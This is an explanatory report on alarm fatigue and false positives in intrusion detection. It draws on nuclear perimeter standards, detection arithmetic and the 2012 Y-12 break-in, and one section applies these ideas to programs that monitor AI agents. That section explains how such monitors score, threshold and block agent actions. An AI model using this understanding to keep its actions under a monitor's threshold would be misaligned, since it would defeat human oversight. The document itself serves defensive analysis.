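# Alarm fatigue and false positives in intrusion detection, and what they imply for monitors of AI agents

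## How alarms work at a guarded site, and how their errors are counted

Intrusion detection means watching a place or a computer system for people and programs that should not be there. Sensors or software raise an alarm when something looks suspicious, and a person usually decides whether the alarm is real. Many alarms are false positives, set off by something harmless such as a rabbit crossing a perimeter or a technician running an unusual command for a good reason. People who meet a lot of false positives tend to answer later alarms more slowly, less often or less carefully, a change researchers call alarm fatigue.

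Nuclear plants, weapons sites and corporate networks have had both problems for decades. Software companies now face them too, because they let AI agents act on computers with little supervision and use other programs to monitor the agents. Physical security is the easiest place to start because it has the most explicit vocabulary.

### Detection, delay and response

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021) lists three key functions of a protection system. Detection establishes that someone is trying to get in. Delay slows the intruder, mostly with fences, walls and locks. Response, usually by guards, stops the theft or sabotage before it is complete.

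A wall slows an intruder whether or not anyone has noticed them, but only the delay after detection helps the guards. Suppose the barriers on the way to a vault would hold an intruder up for ten minutes, and the guards need six minutes to arrive. If an operator confirms the intrusion after two minutes, eight minutes of delay remain and the guards get there in time. If confirmation takes five minutes, only five remain and the guards are late, even though every sensor and barrier worked as designed.

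Security staff call this confirming step assessment. It is necessary because many things besides intruders can set off a sensor. *Assessment* (NRC, 2007), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission web page, lists the usual methods: cameras (ideally with instant replay of the moment the alarm tripped), officers in guard towers, and officers who go and look. *Glossary of Security Terms for Nuclear Power Reactors* (Roundtree and Chalk, 2017) lists assessing alarms among the alarm station operator's duties, along with monitoring the security systems, starting the response and notifying support agencies on and off the site.

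Nuclear guidance treats assessment as part of detection. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a technical report for the NRC's licensees, states that "detection without assessment is not considered detection." The IAEA calculates the probability of detection by multiplying the probability that a sensor reacts to an intruder by the probability that the operator then assesses the alarm correctly. If the sensors react to 95% of intruders and the operators recognise 80% of the resulting alarms as real, the site detects 76% of intruders. Improving the sensors alone cannot raise that figure above 80%.

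In computer security, "detection probability" usually means only the chance that a real intrusion raises an alarm, before anyone has assessed it. The formulas below need this narrower sense because they describe the detector separately from the person who responds to its alarms.

### Nuisance alarms, false alarms and false positives

A nuisance alarm has a real but harmless cause outside the equipment. Bowen and colleagues report that the microwave sensors many sites use along their fences can be set off by the first few seconds of a hard rain, wind rippling a large puddle, or a flock of birds. A false alarm comes from the equipment itself, from causes such as poor design or a failing component. (The IAEA counts false alarms as one kind of nuisance alarm, but most people treat the two as separate.) The distinction helps a site choose the right fix, since better drainage may stop alarms set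 off by puddles but won't repair a faulty circuit.

The nuclear literature also uses a second definition of a false alarm. The NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997), a regulatory guide, defines a false alarm as one "generated without an apparent cause", and a nuisance alarm as one with an identified and harmless cause. Bowen and colleagues use the equipment-based definition in one chapter and the no-apparent-cause definition in another. The two definitions can classify the same alarm differently. If a fox trips a sensor and leaves before the operator looks at the camera, the alarm is a nuisance alarm under the equipment-based definition, but the operator would log it as a false alarm. The operator would also log "no apparent cause" for an alarm set off by an intruder they failed to spot. The equipment-based definition is better for comparing cases because it does not depend on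 how well the operator looked.

Computer security mostly drops the distinction and calls any alarm on a harmless event a false positive. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, found the term too vague to be much use. They interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres, the teams that review alarms from an organisation's computers and networks. The practitioners distinguished false alarms, which had no real security event behind them, from "benign triggers", which correctly matched what the tool was set to detect but came from something the organisation had decided to accept, such as an outdated version of Java that an old system still needs. They said most of the supposed false positives were benign triggers.

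A benign trigger resembles a nuisance alarm. In both, the detector has reacted to the kind of event it is meant to detect, and only knowledge of the surroundings shows that the event was harmless. A more accurate sensor or a tighter rule may not help at all, because the detector lacks context, such as which animals live near the fence or which old software the accounts department depends on.

### The threshold

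A sensor measures a physical quantity that an intruder would change. In a typical microwave sensor, a transmitter sends a beam across a strip of ground, and a receiver tracks small changes in the signal as objects move through the beam. When a change passes a set level, called the threshold, the sensor raises an alarm. The changes caused by people and by large enough animals overlap in size, so no threshold separates the two perfectly.

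Raising the threshold, also called lowering the sensitivity, can only remove alarms. It removes some alarms caused by rabbits and, if the operator raises it far enough, some caused by people. So for a given detector in a given place, reducing false positives this way means more misses, or at best the same number. Lowering the threshold does the reverse.

Software detectors behave the same way. NIST (2003), the US standards institute, points out that an administrator can tune a network detector to catch more attacks or to raise fewer false positives, so a tester has to measure detection probability and false positives with the same configuration. If a vendor takes the two figures from different settings, they describe a combined performance that the product doesn't achieve at any one setting.

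The qualifier "for a given detector" matters because a site can also change the detector or its surroundings. The IAEA lists three ways to reduce nuisance alarms, and only one moves the threshold. A site can remove the cause, for instance by diverting rainwater away from a sensor bed or fencing out blowing vegetation. It can lower the sensitivity, though the IAEA warns that this must not reduce the sensor's ability to detect real intruders too much. Or it can filter alarms, typically by wiring together two sensors that work on different principles, so that an alarm sounds only when both react.

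Filtering alarms by requiring two sensors to react partly avoids the trade-off. Suppose each sensor reacts to 95% of intruders and 1% of passing animals. If their errors were independent, the pair would react to only one animal in 10,000, but also to only about 90% of intruders. Real sensors rarely err independently, since one storm can upset both, so the reduction in nuisance alarms is likely to be smaller. The IAEA judges that such a pair lets each sensor run at high sensitivity without the usual nuisance alarms, but senses fewer intruders than either sensor alone. Where a site needs the higher probability of sensing, the handbook advises considering mounting the two separately.

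### Error rates and precision

Several numbers describe how a detector errs. People confuse them constantly, mostly because each is a share of something different.

| Measure | What it is |
|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of all events that are harmful |
| Detection probability | The share of harmful events that raise an alarm |
| Miss rate | The share of harmful events that raise no alarm |
| False positive rate | The share of harmless events that raise an alarm |
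| Precision | The share of alarms that point to a harmful event |

Detection probability and miss rate always add up to one, but false positive rate and precision have no such fixed relationship, which causes most of the confusion. A phrase like "99% false positives" most naturally means that one alarm in a hundred was real, which is a precision of 1%. The same detector's false positive rate could be far below 1% if it raised no alarm for an enormous number of harmless events.

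Guarded sites seldom report a false positive rate in this sense. The IAEA defines the nuisance alarm rate as the number of alarms over a period, such as one per hour or one per day, and the NRC's numerical limits for nuclear sites take the same form. Presumably this is because nobody can count the harmless events, such as gusts of wind, that could have set off an alarm. Misses are even harder to count because a missed intruder leaves no alarm to review, so sites have to stage test intrusions to estimate them. A year with no known intrusions is only weak evidence that the system misses few intruders. The IAEA similarly notes that the absence of attacks on a site does not prove that its defences deterred anyone.

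Precision can be worked out from the base rate *b*, the detection probability *d* and the false positive rate *f*. Out of *N* events, *bN* are harmful, and *bdN* of those raise an alarm. The remaining (1 − *b*)*N* events are harmless, and (1 − *b*)*fN* of them raise an alarm too. Precision is the real alarms divided by all alarms, and *N* cancels out:

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

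When harmful events are rare, 1 − *b* is almost one, so the false positives in the denominator are roughly *f*. The real alarms can't exceed *b*, even if the detector catches every attack. If such a detector has a false positive rate equal to the base rate, only about half its alarms are real. To do much better, its false positive rate must be well below the base rate, which is very hard to achieve on computer networks, where attacks are a minute share of all events.

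Harmless events are so common that even a very small share of them outnumbers all the harmful ones. The person answering the alarms sees only the events that set one off, so precision determines how much of their work goes to false alarms. Precision can be very low even when a detector scores well on other measures. Raising the threshold usually improves it, but the detector then misses more harmful events, as described above.

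### AI agents and their monitors

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps on its own. Asked to fix a software bug, it might list the files, read a few, edit one, run the tests and use the results to choose its next step. It acts through operating system commands and through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs such as a web browser, a mail service or a database. The monitor is a second program, often also a language model, that receives a record of these steps. The record normally holds the commands and tool calls, often their results, and sometimes the reasoning the agent's model wrote before acting. The monitor uses this record to estimate how suspicious the behaviour is. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the monitor either raises an alarm for a human reviewer or blocks the action. An agent that deletes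 a thousand files because its user asked it to is a likely source of benign triggers.

The consequences of a monitor's mistakes depend on whether it alerts or blocks. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) makes the same distinction for networks. An intrusion detection system reports possible incidents to administrators, while an intrusion prevention system can also try to stop them, for example by cutting a connection. A false positive takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time if the system only alerts, but if the system blocks, it halts legitimate work before anyone has assessed it. Alahmadi and colleagues report that most security operations centres avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business, because false positives have left them with little trust in their tools.

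### Why a real alarm may bring no response

If an alarm correctly signals something harmful and still nobody stops it, at least four different things can have gone wrong on the human side, and they need different fixes.

Alarm fatigue depends on the operator's past experience with alarms. After hundreds of alarms that needed no action, an operator learns that alarms at the site mean little, which may be a sound conclusion given how few needed action. Rest does not undo this learning, but higher precision might over time.

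The vigilance decrement is a decline in a watcher's ability to notice rare signals over hours on watch. It can occur without false alarms, even when nothing happens on the screen. Better precision therefore will not prevent it, and shorter watches are the more obvious thing to try.

Operators are overloaded when alarms arrive faster than they can clear them. An operator who needs five minutes for each alarm can clear twelve in an hour. If twenty arrive in that hour, eight have to wait, even if the operator is rested and trusts the alarms. Extra staff will fix overload but not necessarily alarm fatigue, because each new person sees the same mixture of real and false alarms.

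Finally, an operator can give an alarm full attention and still misjudge it. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* describes a field study in which 12 employees of a security operations centre judged which real alarms from their own workplace pointed to true security problems. They were right in 83% of cases but gave correct explanations less often. The sample is small and comes from one centre, and the 83% figure does not show how many errors were missed threats and how many were harmless events mistaken for threats. Still, the employees got about one alarm in six wrong when judging it was their only task, which suggests that attention is not enough. Operators in that position need better evidence about each alarm more than they need rest or fewer alarms.

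It can be hard to tell these failures apart afterwards. In 2013 attackers stole customers' card data from the US retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a newly installed malware detector raised an alarm, and the company's security team in Bangalore passed it on to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. They suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm, which would make this a case of alarm fatigue. Target's security staff had also switched off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files, which fits with distrust, though many other centres do the same. But an overloaded team could also have failed to act, and so could an analyst who looked carefully and misjudged. Only the vigilance decrement seems a poor fit, because the Bangalore team had already noticed the alarm.

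## The US standard for perimeter alarms at nuclear sites

Since the 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published figures in Regulatory Guide 5.44 for how many missed intruders and needless alarms a US nuclear site can accept. In the current edition, from 1997, the NRC asks that a perimeter system detect at least 90% of intruders, with 95% statistical confidence, and produce no more than one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day. A zone is a stretch of perimeter with its own alarm, usually at most 100 metres long.

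Federal regulations require a nuclear power plant to detect people who get through its perimeter or try to. The guide describes one way of doing so that NRC staff will accept. The guide is not law, so a site can use another method if it shows that the method satisfies the regulations.

### How the numbers changed

The standard in the 1976 edition was 95 detections in 100 attempts, with no confidence level. In 1980 the NRC lowered the figure to 90% but added the 95% confidence requirement. The new standard was not obviously weaker, because a detection rate means little without the number of tests. For example, a sensor with a true detection probability of only 78% would detect at least 19 out of 20 test intruders, a rate of 95% or better, about one time in twenty. The NRC revised the guide to match stricter security regulations published in November 1979, and added appendices on how to run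 the tests and calculate the confidence limits.

| | 1980 edition | 1997 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 90%, with 95% confidence | 90%, with 95% confidence |
| False alarms per zone | One per week | One per day |
| Nuisance alarms per zone | One per week | One per day |
| Usual maximum zone length | 200 metres | 100 metres |
| Simple test of each zone | Every 7 days | Every 7 days |
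| Full performance test | Every quarter | Every six months, or spread over a year |

The 1997 edition covered newer equipment, such as fibre optic sensors, and offered sites a less burdensome way of testing. It also raised the tolerated alarm rates sevenfold, though the NRC gave no reason in the guide. The most likely explanation is better cameras. The 1980 edition had already allowed one alarm of each kind per day in zones that staff could observe fully at all times, by eye or on closed-circuit television. By 1997 the NRC was recommending cameras that display the zone as soon as an alarm sounds, so this exception probably applied to most zones.

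NRC staff called the 1997 edition "technically out of date" in their *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* of June 2020 and said it did not account for newer sensor technologies or security rules adopted in 2009. In 2023 the agency invited comments on a replacement, its *Draft Regulatory Guide*, and scheduled a meeting about it that April with the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body. The draft was meant mainly to reflect the updated regulations and clarify the tests, and it kept the 90% and 95% figures and the daily alarm limits. In September 2026 the 1997 edition was still the latest listed in the NRC's index of these guides, *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*.

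### How a site demonstrates 90% detection

The NRC wants the system to detect anyone weighing at least 35 kg, whether they run, walk, crawl, jump or roll. At least once every seven days, someone crosses each zone to check that the alarm goes off. This test finds dead sensors, but it is a weak check on the 90% detection rate, because a sensor that detected only 80% of crossings would still pass four weeks out of five.

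The full performance test is much harder. Every six months, and after any repair or breakdown, testers cross each zone 30 times at its most vulnerable point, using a mix of movements. The sensor must detect all 30 crossings. Testers take the zones in random order so that a difference between morning and afternoon conditions isn't mistaken for a difference between zones.

The number 30 comes from a calculation. If a sensor's true detection probability were 90% and the tests were independent, it would detect 30 crossings in a row with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%. A worse sensor would have a smaller chance. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the true probability is above 90%, and the NRC's 1980 appendix gives a lower 95% confidence limit of 90.5%.

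In practice, a sensor needs a true detection probability much higher than 90% to pass reliably. At 95%, it would get a perfect score only about 21% of the time, and at 99%, about 74% of the time.

If a sensor misses one crossing in 30 and staff find nothing wrong with it, the site can run ten more tests and pass with 39 detections out of 40. The table of passing scores also includes 48 out of 50. Both results are weaker evidence than 30 out of 30, because their lower confidence limits are 88.7% and 87.9%. The NRC acknowledged this in 1980, when it relaxed the criterion to 88% for zones with fewer than 100 tests. The 1997 edition keeps the same passing scores but omits the explanation. The extra ten tests also raise the chance that a 90% sensor passes from about 4% to about 9%, so "90% with 95% confidence" slightly overstates what a pass can show.

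The easier option introduced in 1997 replaces the simple weekly crossing with one demanding test per zone per week. A zone that records 50 detections in a year, with no more than two misses, needs no separate performance test unless it breaks down or needs repair. The NRC said it wanted better testing with less work for the site. Spreading the tests over a year also exposes each sensor to more kinds of weather than a single session would.

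These tests cover the sensors but not the operators who assess the alarms. The tester warns the alarm stations before the weekly crossing, and the performance test counts an alarm as a success. The 90% therefore excludes assessment. If the sensors detected 90% of intruders and operators correctly assessed 90% of those alarms, the site would detect only 81% of intruders. The NRC requires a means of assessing alarms and wants operators to be able to identify the cause before it disappears from view, but the guide sets no figure for how often their assessments should be correct.

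### Why detection and alarm rates go together

A site could easily meet either limit alone, by disconnecting its sensors to avoid nuisance alarms or by letting them sound continuously to avoid missing intruders. In 1980, the NRC explicitly linked the two when it asked sites to keep within the alarm limits "while maintaining proper detection sensitivity."

Limiting nuisance alarms while also requiring zones to pass the detection test gives sites a reason to deal with the cause of the alarms. Suppose a zone beside some trees produces five nuisance alarms a day in autumn. The quickest remedy is to lower the sensor's sensitivity until only one remains, and the site could stop there if the NRC limited only alarms. But a setting that misses too many people should eventually fail the detection test, and the site will then have to cut back the trees or install a different sensor.

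The guide has a small gap. The NRC asks sites to record their settings and justify any change, but it doesn't expressly call for a new performance test when only a setting has changed. A site that lowers the sensitivity too far might therefore not find out for six months.

The limit of one alarm of each kind per day is also more flexible than the detection requirement, and is better understood as a starting target than a fixed ceiling. Nuisance alarms depend so heavily on location that the NRC tells sites to collect data for the first year after installing a system and then set their own rates. A site can change its security plan commitments to match, as long as the plan does not become less effective.

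### Tuning a zone

Much of the NRC's advice on nuisance alarms concerns the ground around the sensor. It advises sites to treat or surface the soil so that nothing grows in the detection zone, keep pedestrians and vehicles away from it, and remove food and water that might attract animals. For microwave sensors, the guide's checklist limits grass to 10 cm and suggests gravel beds or a cambered surface to prevent puddles.

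Sites have to choose sensors that suit the local weather. Infrared beams may be a poor choice where fog is common, and rain heavier than about 5.6 cm an hour is likely to set off microwave sensors. Weather also affects detection, and the NRC suggests that bad weather may be a particularly good time to run a realistic test. The IAEA recommends trying different sensors in a test area on the site, in all seasons, before choosing a complete system. It adds that some buried sensors may need seasonal adjustment where the ground freezes, to keep their sensitivity the same all year.

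Dividing the perimeter into zones lets the operator know where to look when an alarm goes off. The NRC recommends zones short enough for a person standing at one end to see all the way to the other. Staff can also test or repair one zone while the rest of the perimeter stays protected. Newer buried cables allow finer tuning, according to the IAEA, because a site can vary the alarm threshold along the cable to suit the surrounding ground.

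When authorised people need to cross a zone, operators can put it into "access mode", which suppresses intrusion alarms but keeps tamper protection on. This avoids predictable nuisance alarms but leaves the zone without a working intrusion sensor, so the NRC wants the system to signal the change both audibly and visibly.

When a sensor breaks down, the site must use compensatory measures, such as posting an officer to watch the zone. The NRC wants repairs done quickly so that sites do not overuse these measures, and it reports that dedicated on-site maintenance technicians have worked well. The alarm system at the Y-12 weapons plant had decayed from neglect by the time intruders entered in 2012.

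### Combining two sensors

If no single sensor performs well enough in a zone, the site can install two, and the NRC advises using two that work on different principles. The site then has to decide whether an alarm should sound when either sensor reacts or only when both do.

Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the probabilities that each sensor reacts to an intruder, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ the probabilities that each reacts to a harmless disturbance, such as a gust of wind. If the sensors react independently, then requiring both gives:

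detection = *d*₁ × *d*₂

false positives = *f*₁ × *f*₂

Accepting an alarm from either one gives:

detection = 1 − (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂)

false positives = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂)

A hypothetical zone has 50 harmless disturbances a day and two sensors. Each sensor detects 90% of intruders and reacts to 2% of the disturbances, so each alone would produce one nuisance alarm a day, which is the NRC's limit.

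| Arrangement | Intruders detected | Disturbances that raise an alarm | Nuisance alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90% | 2% | 1 |
| Either sensor | 99% | 3.96% | About 2 |
| Both sensors | 81% | 0.04% | 0.02 |
| Both sensors, at higher sensitivity | 90.25% | 1% | 0.5 |

Neither way of combining the sensors meets both limits at the original settings. Accepting an alarm from either sensor produces too many nuisance alarms, and requiring both misses too many intruders. But requiring both produces so few nuisance alarms that the site can make each sensor more sensitive and still stay under the alarm limit. In the last row, each sensor detects 95% of intruders and reacts to 10% of disturbances. Each would produce five nuisance alarms a day on its own, but the pair meets both limits. A combination can therefore raise detection and reduce nuisance alarms at once, as the NRC suggested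 in 1980.

The sensors will not be fully independent in a storm, because one gust can shake a fence carrying a vibration sensor and ripple the puddles in front of a microwave sensor. If, at the original settings, half of each sensor's nuisance alarms come from gusts that set off both, the pair will react together to about 1% of disturbances instead of 0.04%. That is one nuisance alarm every two days instead of one every 50. Most of these alarms would come during storms, when operators are busiest and the cameras show the least.

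The same conditions can also make both sensors miss the same intruders. In that case, accepting an alarm from either sensor will detect little more than the 90% that one would catch alone. Using different technologies reduces this overlap, but operators can measure how much remains only by testing the two sensors together in the site's own weather.

### What a numerical limit leaves open

The IAEA handbook's guidance on sensor performance, by contrast, calls for a probability of sensing "as high as possible" and a probability of false or nuisance alarms "as low as possible", with no figure for either. The handbook warns that nobody can assign a specific detection probability to a sensor, whatever the manufacturer claims, because performance depends on the installation, the settings, the weather, the age of the equipment and the intruder.

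This is a weaker objection to the NRC's 90% than it may seem, because the NRC applies that figure to an installed zone, which the site has to keep testing, and the IAEA also recommends periodic performance tests. The bigger difference is over alarm rates. If the target is "as low as possible", a security manager can't tell when a zone is quiet enough, and an inspector has little to check. A fixed number solves both problems, but it suits some places better than others. A mediocre sensor might meet the limit in a sheltered spot while a good one fails on a windy coast. The NRC starts with a common number and adjusts it after a year of local data, which seems a sensible compromise.

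The IAEA's nuisance alarm rate also includes false alarms and planned sensor tests, so it is not directly comparable to the NRC's. A zone with two nuisance alarms a day by the IAEA's definition could be within the NRC's limits.

An overall detection rate can also hide a specific weakness. In an example from the NRC's 1980 appendix, a zone detects 57 of 60 test crossings, which is enough to pass. But all three misses involve the same kind of movement, which the sensor detects only 9 times out of 12. The NRC advises sites to look for such patterns and run more tests when they find one, since three misses could be a coincidence.

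The limits also do not guarantee that operators will have a manageable number of alarms, or that those alarms are likely to be real. A two-kilometre perimeter divided into 100-metre zones has 20 zones. At one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day, its operators would receive 40 alarms a day, or 14,600 a year, and in most years probably none would come from an intruder. A site could therefore meet the standard while the precision of its alarms was close to zero. A perimeter twice as long could produce twice as many alarms and still comply, because the NRC sets no limit per site or per operator. Whether one person could assess them all would depend on how long each alarm took to assess and how many arrived at once.

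## The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 weapons plant

In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear protesters broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reached the building that holds the country's main store of weapons-grade uranium. Several alarms went off and guards knew about them immediately, but the protesters had time to paint Bible verses on the building, splash it with blood and hammer on its wall before an officer arrived.

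Writers often cite the break-in as a case of alarm fatigue because false positives were routine at Y-12. Other causes were a broken camera that the guards needed and a backlog of repairs that managers had let build up. The most detailed public account of these causes is the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), published a month after the break-in.

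Y-12 belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, so the NRC's alarm limits did not apply there. One private contractor, B&W Y-12, ran the plant and maintained its sensors and cameras, and another, WSI Oak Ridge, supplied the guards.

### The night of the break-in

The protesters were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun; Michael Walli, 63; and Greg Boertje-Obed, a 57-year-old house painter. *Break-In at Y-12* (Schlosser, 2015) reports that they set out from a nearby church at about half past two and walked towards the wooded ridge between them and the plant. They wanted to mark the uranium building with their own blood to protest against nuclear weapons.

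The boundary fence on the ridge had no sensors, and the alarms began at an inner perimeter of three fences around the building. Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, described this layout at a hearing that September, which the House Committee on Energy and Commerce published as *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). He said that if the system had worked properly, guards would have arrived within a minute or two of the first alarms.

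According to the Inspector General, nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer at a post inside the building, right beside where the protesters got in, checked the area with a movable camera. The camera showed two of the protesters, who had already come through the outermost of the three fences and were cutting the next one, but the officer did not notice them. Meanwhile, a second officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside.

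When the protesters began hammering on the wall, officers heard them and assumed they were maintenance workers. Peter Stockton and Lydia Dennett of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Security at Y-12 nun too good* (2012) that guards responded at around 4:30 a.m. The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle briefly to take a phone call from a supervisor. He told investigators that he noticed the protesters only when they walked up to surrender. A supervisor then arrived and took control, and the plant went into lockdown.

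The exact response time is not public. At the hearing, Inspector General Gregory Friedman said he could not discuss the timeline and referred members to a classified briefing. The delay was shorter than the two hours between the church and the guards' arrival, because the protesters spent part of that time walking outside the range of any sensor. But it must have been much longer than Poneman's one or two minutes, because after the first alarms the protesters still had to get through the remaining fences, hang their banners and paint the wall.

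### A working alarm without a working camera

The sensors worked as intended, but assessment, which nuclear guidance treats as part of detection, failed. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, a Department of Energy review had concluded that Y-12's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. The Inspector General did not dispute this, but pointed out that the reviewers had examined only the alarm system.

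A fixed camera covering the place where the protesters got in had been out of service for about six months. NNSA's rules required guards to assess alarms with fixed cameras, or with movable ones locked in position, but guard force officials believed ordinary movable cameras were acceptable. A second piece of equipment, which the Inspector General did not identify, had also failed. If it had worked, guards would probably have detected the protesters as soon as they entered the alarmed zone. Nobody knew how long it had been broken, because the plant's tests checked only whether the device was sending a signal, not whether all its features worked.

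Nobody gave guards a list of broken equipment at the start of a shift, so they often found out that a camera had failed only when they tried to use it to assess an alarm.

Losing a camera also makes each false positive in its zone take longer to check. Suppose a site has 200 alarms a day, and an operator with a camera can dismiss a harmless one in 30 seconds, while sending an officer to look takes ten minutes. If a tenth of the alarms come from zones without a working camera, those 20 alarms take 200 minutes of staff time, while the other 180 take only 90. Guards then have a strong incentive to assume that an alarm is harmless. They may also never learn what caused it, so each unexplained alarm can make the next one seem less important.

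Public estimates of the share of cameras that were not working range from 10%, in a book review by Wellerstein (2016), to 20%, in an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015). The location of the failures matters more than the share, because the broken fixed camera covered the stretch the guards needed to see.

### Why the repairs did not happen

B&W Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", which allowed it to delay repairs. Pantex, a similar weapons plant in Texas, classed its cameras as critical. The Department of Energy required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours, but NNSA's policy set no time limit. After the break-in, Y-12 reclassified its cameras within a day.

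At least some of the repairs were simple. The department's security chief, Glenn Podonsky, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that one camera took 24 hours to fix and another needed only someone to reset a tripped switch. Friedman doubted that the second fault was quite as simple as that.

Staffing was part of the problem. According to the Inspector General, B&W Y-12 had moved maintenance workers to install a new security system without hiring replacements, so the repair backlog grew. *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014), ExchangeMonitor's summary of the department's own security review, adds that headquarters had recommended cutting the number of alarm technicians, although Y-12 officials wanted more.

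In the meantime, the plant relied on compensatory measures, such as sending an officer to inspect an area when an alarm sounded and the camera was broken. These measures are meant to be temporary, but NNSA's Neile Miller explained in written answers to the House Committee on Armed Services' *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013) that they were often cheaper than repairs and that the contractor had too little incentive to fix the equipment quickly. Staff also chose each measure case by case, without considering how much protection the site had lost overall.

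Federal officials at the site received a daily list of broken equipment. They told the Inspector General that under NNSA's system of contractor self-assessment, they could not intervene if the contractor had recorded each fault and put a compensatory measure in place. In the year before the break-in, the contractor earned an "excellent" rating for its security work.

NNSA's head, Thomas D'Agostino, told Congress that the reports his agency received had contained warning signs, but that with too many indicators "the real indicator gets lost in the noise." Managers had a problem similar to the guards', because they kept receiving reports of faults, most of which had caused no harm so far, and had no good way to pick out the ones that mattered.

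### The evidence that guards had stopped trusting the alarms

The Inspector General's report contains little about false alarms. Its main evidence is the opinion of one senior NNSA security official, who thought that false alarms and the overuse of compensatory measures "may have led to complacency" among the guards. The investigators published no alarm counts and no statement from a guard that he had ignored an alarm because earlier ones had been false.

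Friedman went further two weeks later, when he testified to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that squirrels and other animals had caused a "huge number of false alarms" (strictly, nuisance alarms), and that the guards had become somewhat numb to them.

In 2015 the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, went further, writing that investigators had concluded that persistent false alarms had "schooled" the people monitoring the sensors to ignore them. That is a reasonable reading of Friedman's testimony, but it is stronger than anything in his written report. It also does not fit the officer who responded to the alarm by checking the area with a camera but failed to see the protesters.

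The number of false positives is uncertain too. Representative Loretta Sanchez put it at hundreds a day in her prepared statement to the House Committee on Armed Services. *How 3 Senior Citizens Almost Stole Nukes*, an interview with the journalist Dan Zak in The Daily Beast, gives more than 1,000 a day. Wellerstein mentions thousands, but he was reviewing Zak's book, so his figure is probably not independent of Zak's. Even 200 a day would exceed what the NRC tolerates at the sites it regulates unless the perimeter had at least 100 zones.

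The guards' response to the hammering reflects a different kind of habituation. Guards said maintenance workers often appeared outside the building at night without warning, so the guards had learned to expect a harmless explanation for noise. NNSA questioned this account. The office that oversees plant shifts confirmed that roofers and repair crews worked early in the morning, but said the guard contractor took part in approving such work. The Inspector General could not reconcile the two versions. A reliable list of that night's scheduled work might have solved this problem, but fewer false alarms would not have.

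### The dispute over the dismissed guard

In August 2012, WSI dismissed Kirk Garland, the first officer to reach the protesters. He had 30 years' experience at nuclear weapons sites. The Inspector General had criticised him, without naming him, for not securing the area, letting the protesters take things out of their backpacks, and looking away from them towards other parts of the site.

Garland said he had lost his job for allegedly turning his back on the protesters, which he did not recall doing. Rice told POGO that Garland had never taken his eyes off them. POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* called for his reinstatement and argued that the real failures were the broken cameras and the ignored alarms. Stockton and Dennett also blamed the two contractors and the energy secretary, Steven Chu, for a culture in which federal officials left contractors alone.

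POGO's explanation of why the protesters got so far is more convincing. Garland arrived after other people had already mishandled the alarms, so his actions at the building can't explain the delay in sending him. His response might have mattered a great deal if the intruders had been armed, but that is a separate failure. The systemic explanation also doesn't excuse the officer who silenced an alarm without looking outside, who could have looked whether or not the cameras worked.

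Others besides Garland faced consequences. Poneman told the House Committee on Armed Services that five guards had been fired, demoted or suspended without pay, and that six senior contractor managers had retired or lost their posts. The committee's chairman, Michael Turner, complained that only one person had been fired. The statements are compatible because Poneman's total included lesser penalties as well as dismissals. In late September, B&W Y-12 announced that it would end WSI's contract.

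### A leaked test and a noisier alarm system

The Department of Energy sent inspectors to Y-12 in August 2012 to test the guards' skills and knowledge. On the night of 29 August, one of them found a copy of the next day's written test in a guard's patrol vehicle. According to the *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012), by the department's Office of Inspector General, the inspectors had emailed the questions and answers to B&W Y-12 so that it could check their accuracy, partly because federal officials at such sites often lacked the knowledge to do so. B&W Y-12 forwarded them to WSI, where supervisors passed them on to the guards who were due to take the test.

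WSI staff all denied meaning to cheat and said they had treated the document as a training aid. The Inspector General had no direct evidence against them but found their account hard to believe, since the document was clearly labelled as a test. NNSA blamed a contractor official for misusing privileged access, while the Inspector General also blamed weak federal oversight. The inspectors rewrote the test. If they had not found the copy, high scores could have made the guards look better prepared than they were.

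Poneman testified that Y-12 had greatly reduced its false and nuisance alarms within weeks of the break-in. Oak Ridge Today reported that by the following May the plant had repaired all its perimeter sensors, cleared the backlog of critical repairs and set a 24-hour standard for new ones.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) is less encouraging. Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on a new alarm and access system called Argus. To stay within budget, it had connected Argus to the old wiring cabinets and sensors instead of replacing them. Argus was more sensitive than the old system, and when it came into use, false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25%, much as if an alarm threshold had been lowered.

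The switch to Argus began around the end of 2011, so at least some of the increase may have come before the break-in. If so, an upgrade intended to improve security could have helped make the guards distrust their alarms.

Between May 2012 and July 2014, false and nuisance alarms averaged more than 35% of the alarms that operators handled each month. Most of the rest presumably came from authorised activity or tests. Operators told the auditors that the constant distraction made it harder to work efficiently.

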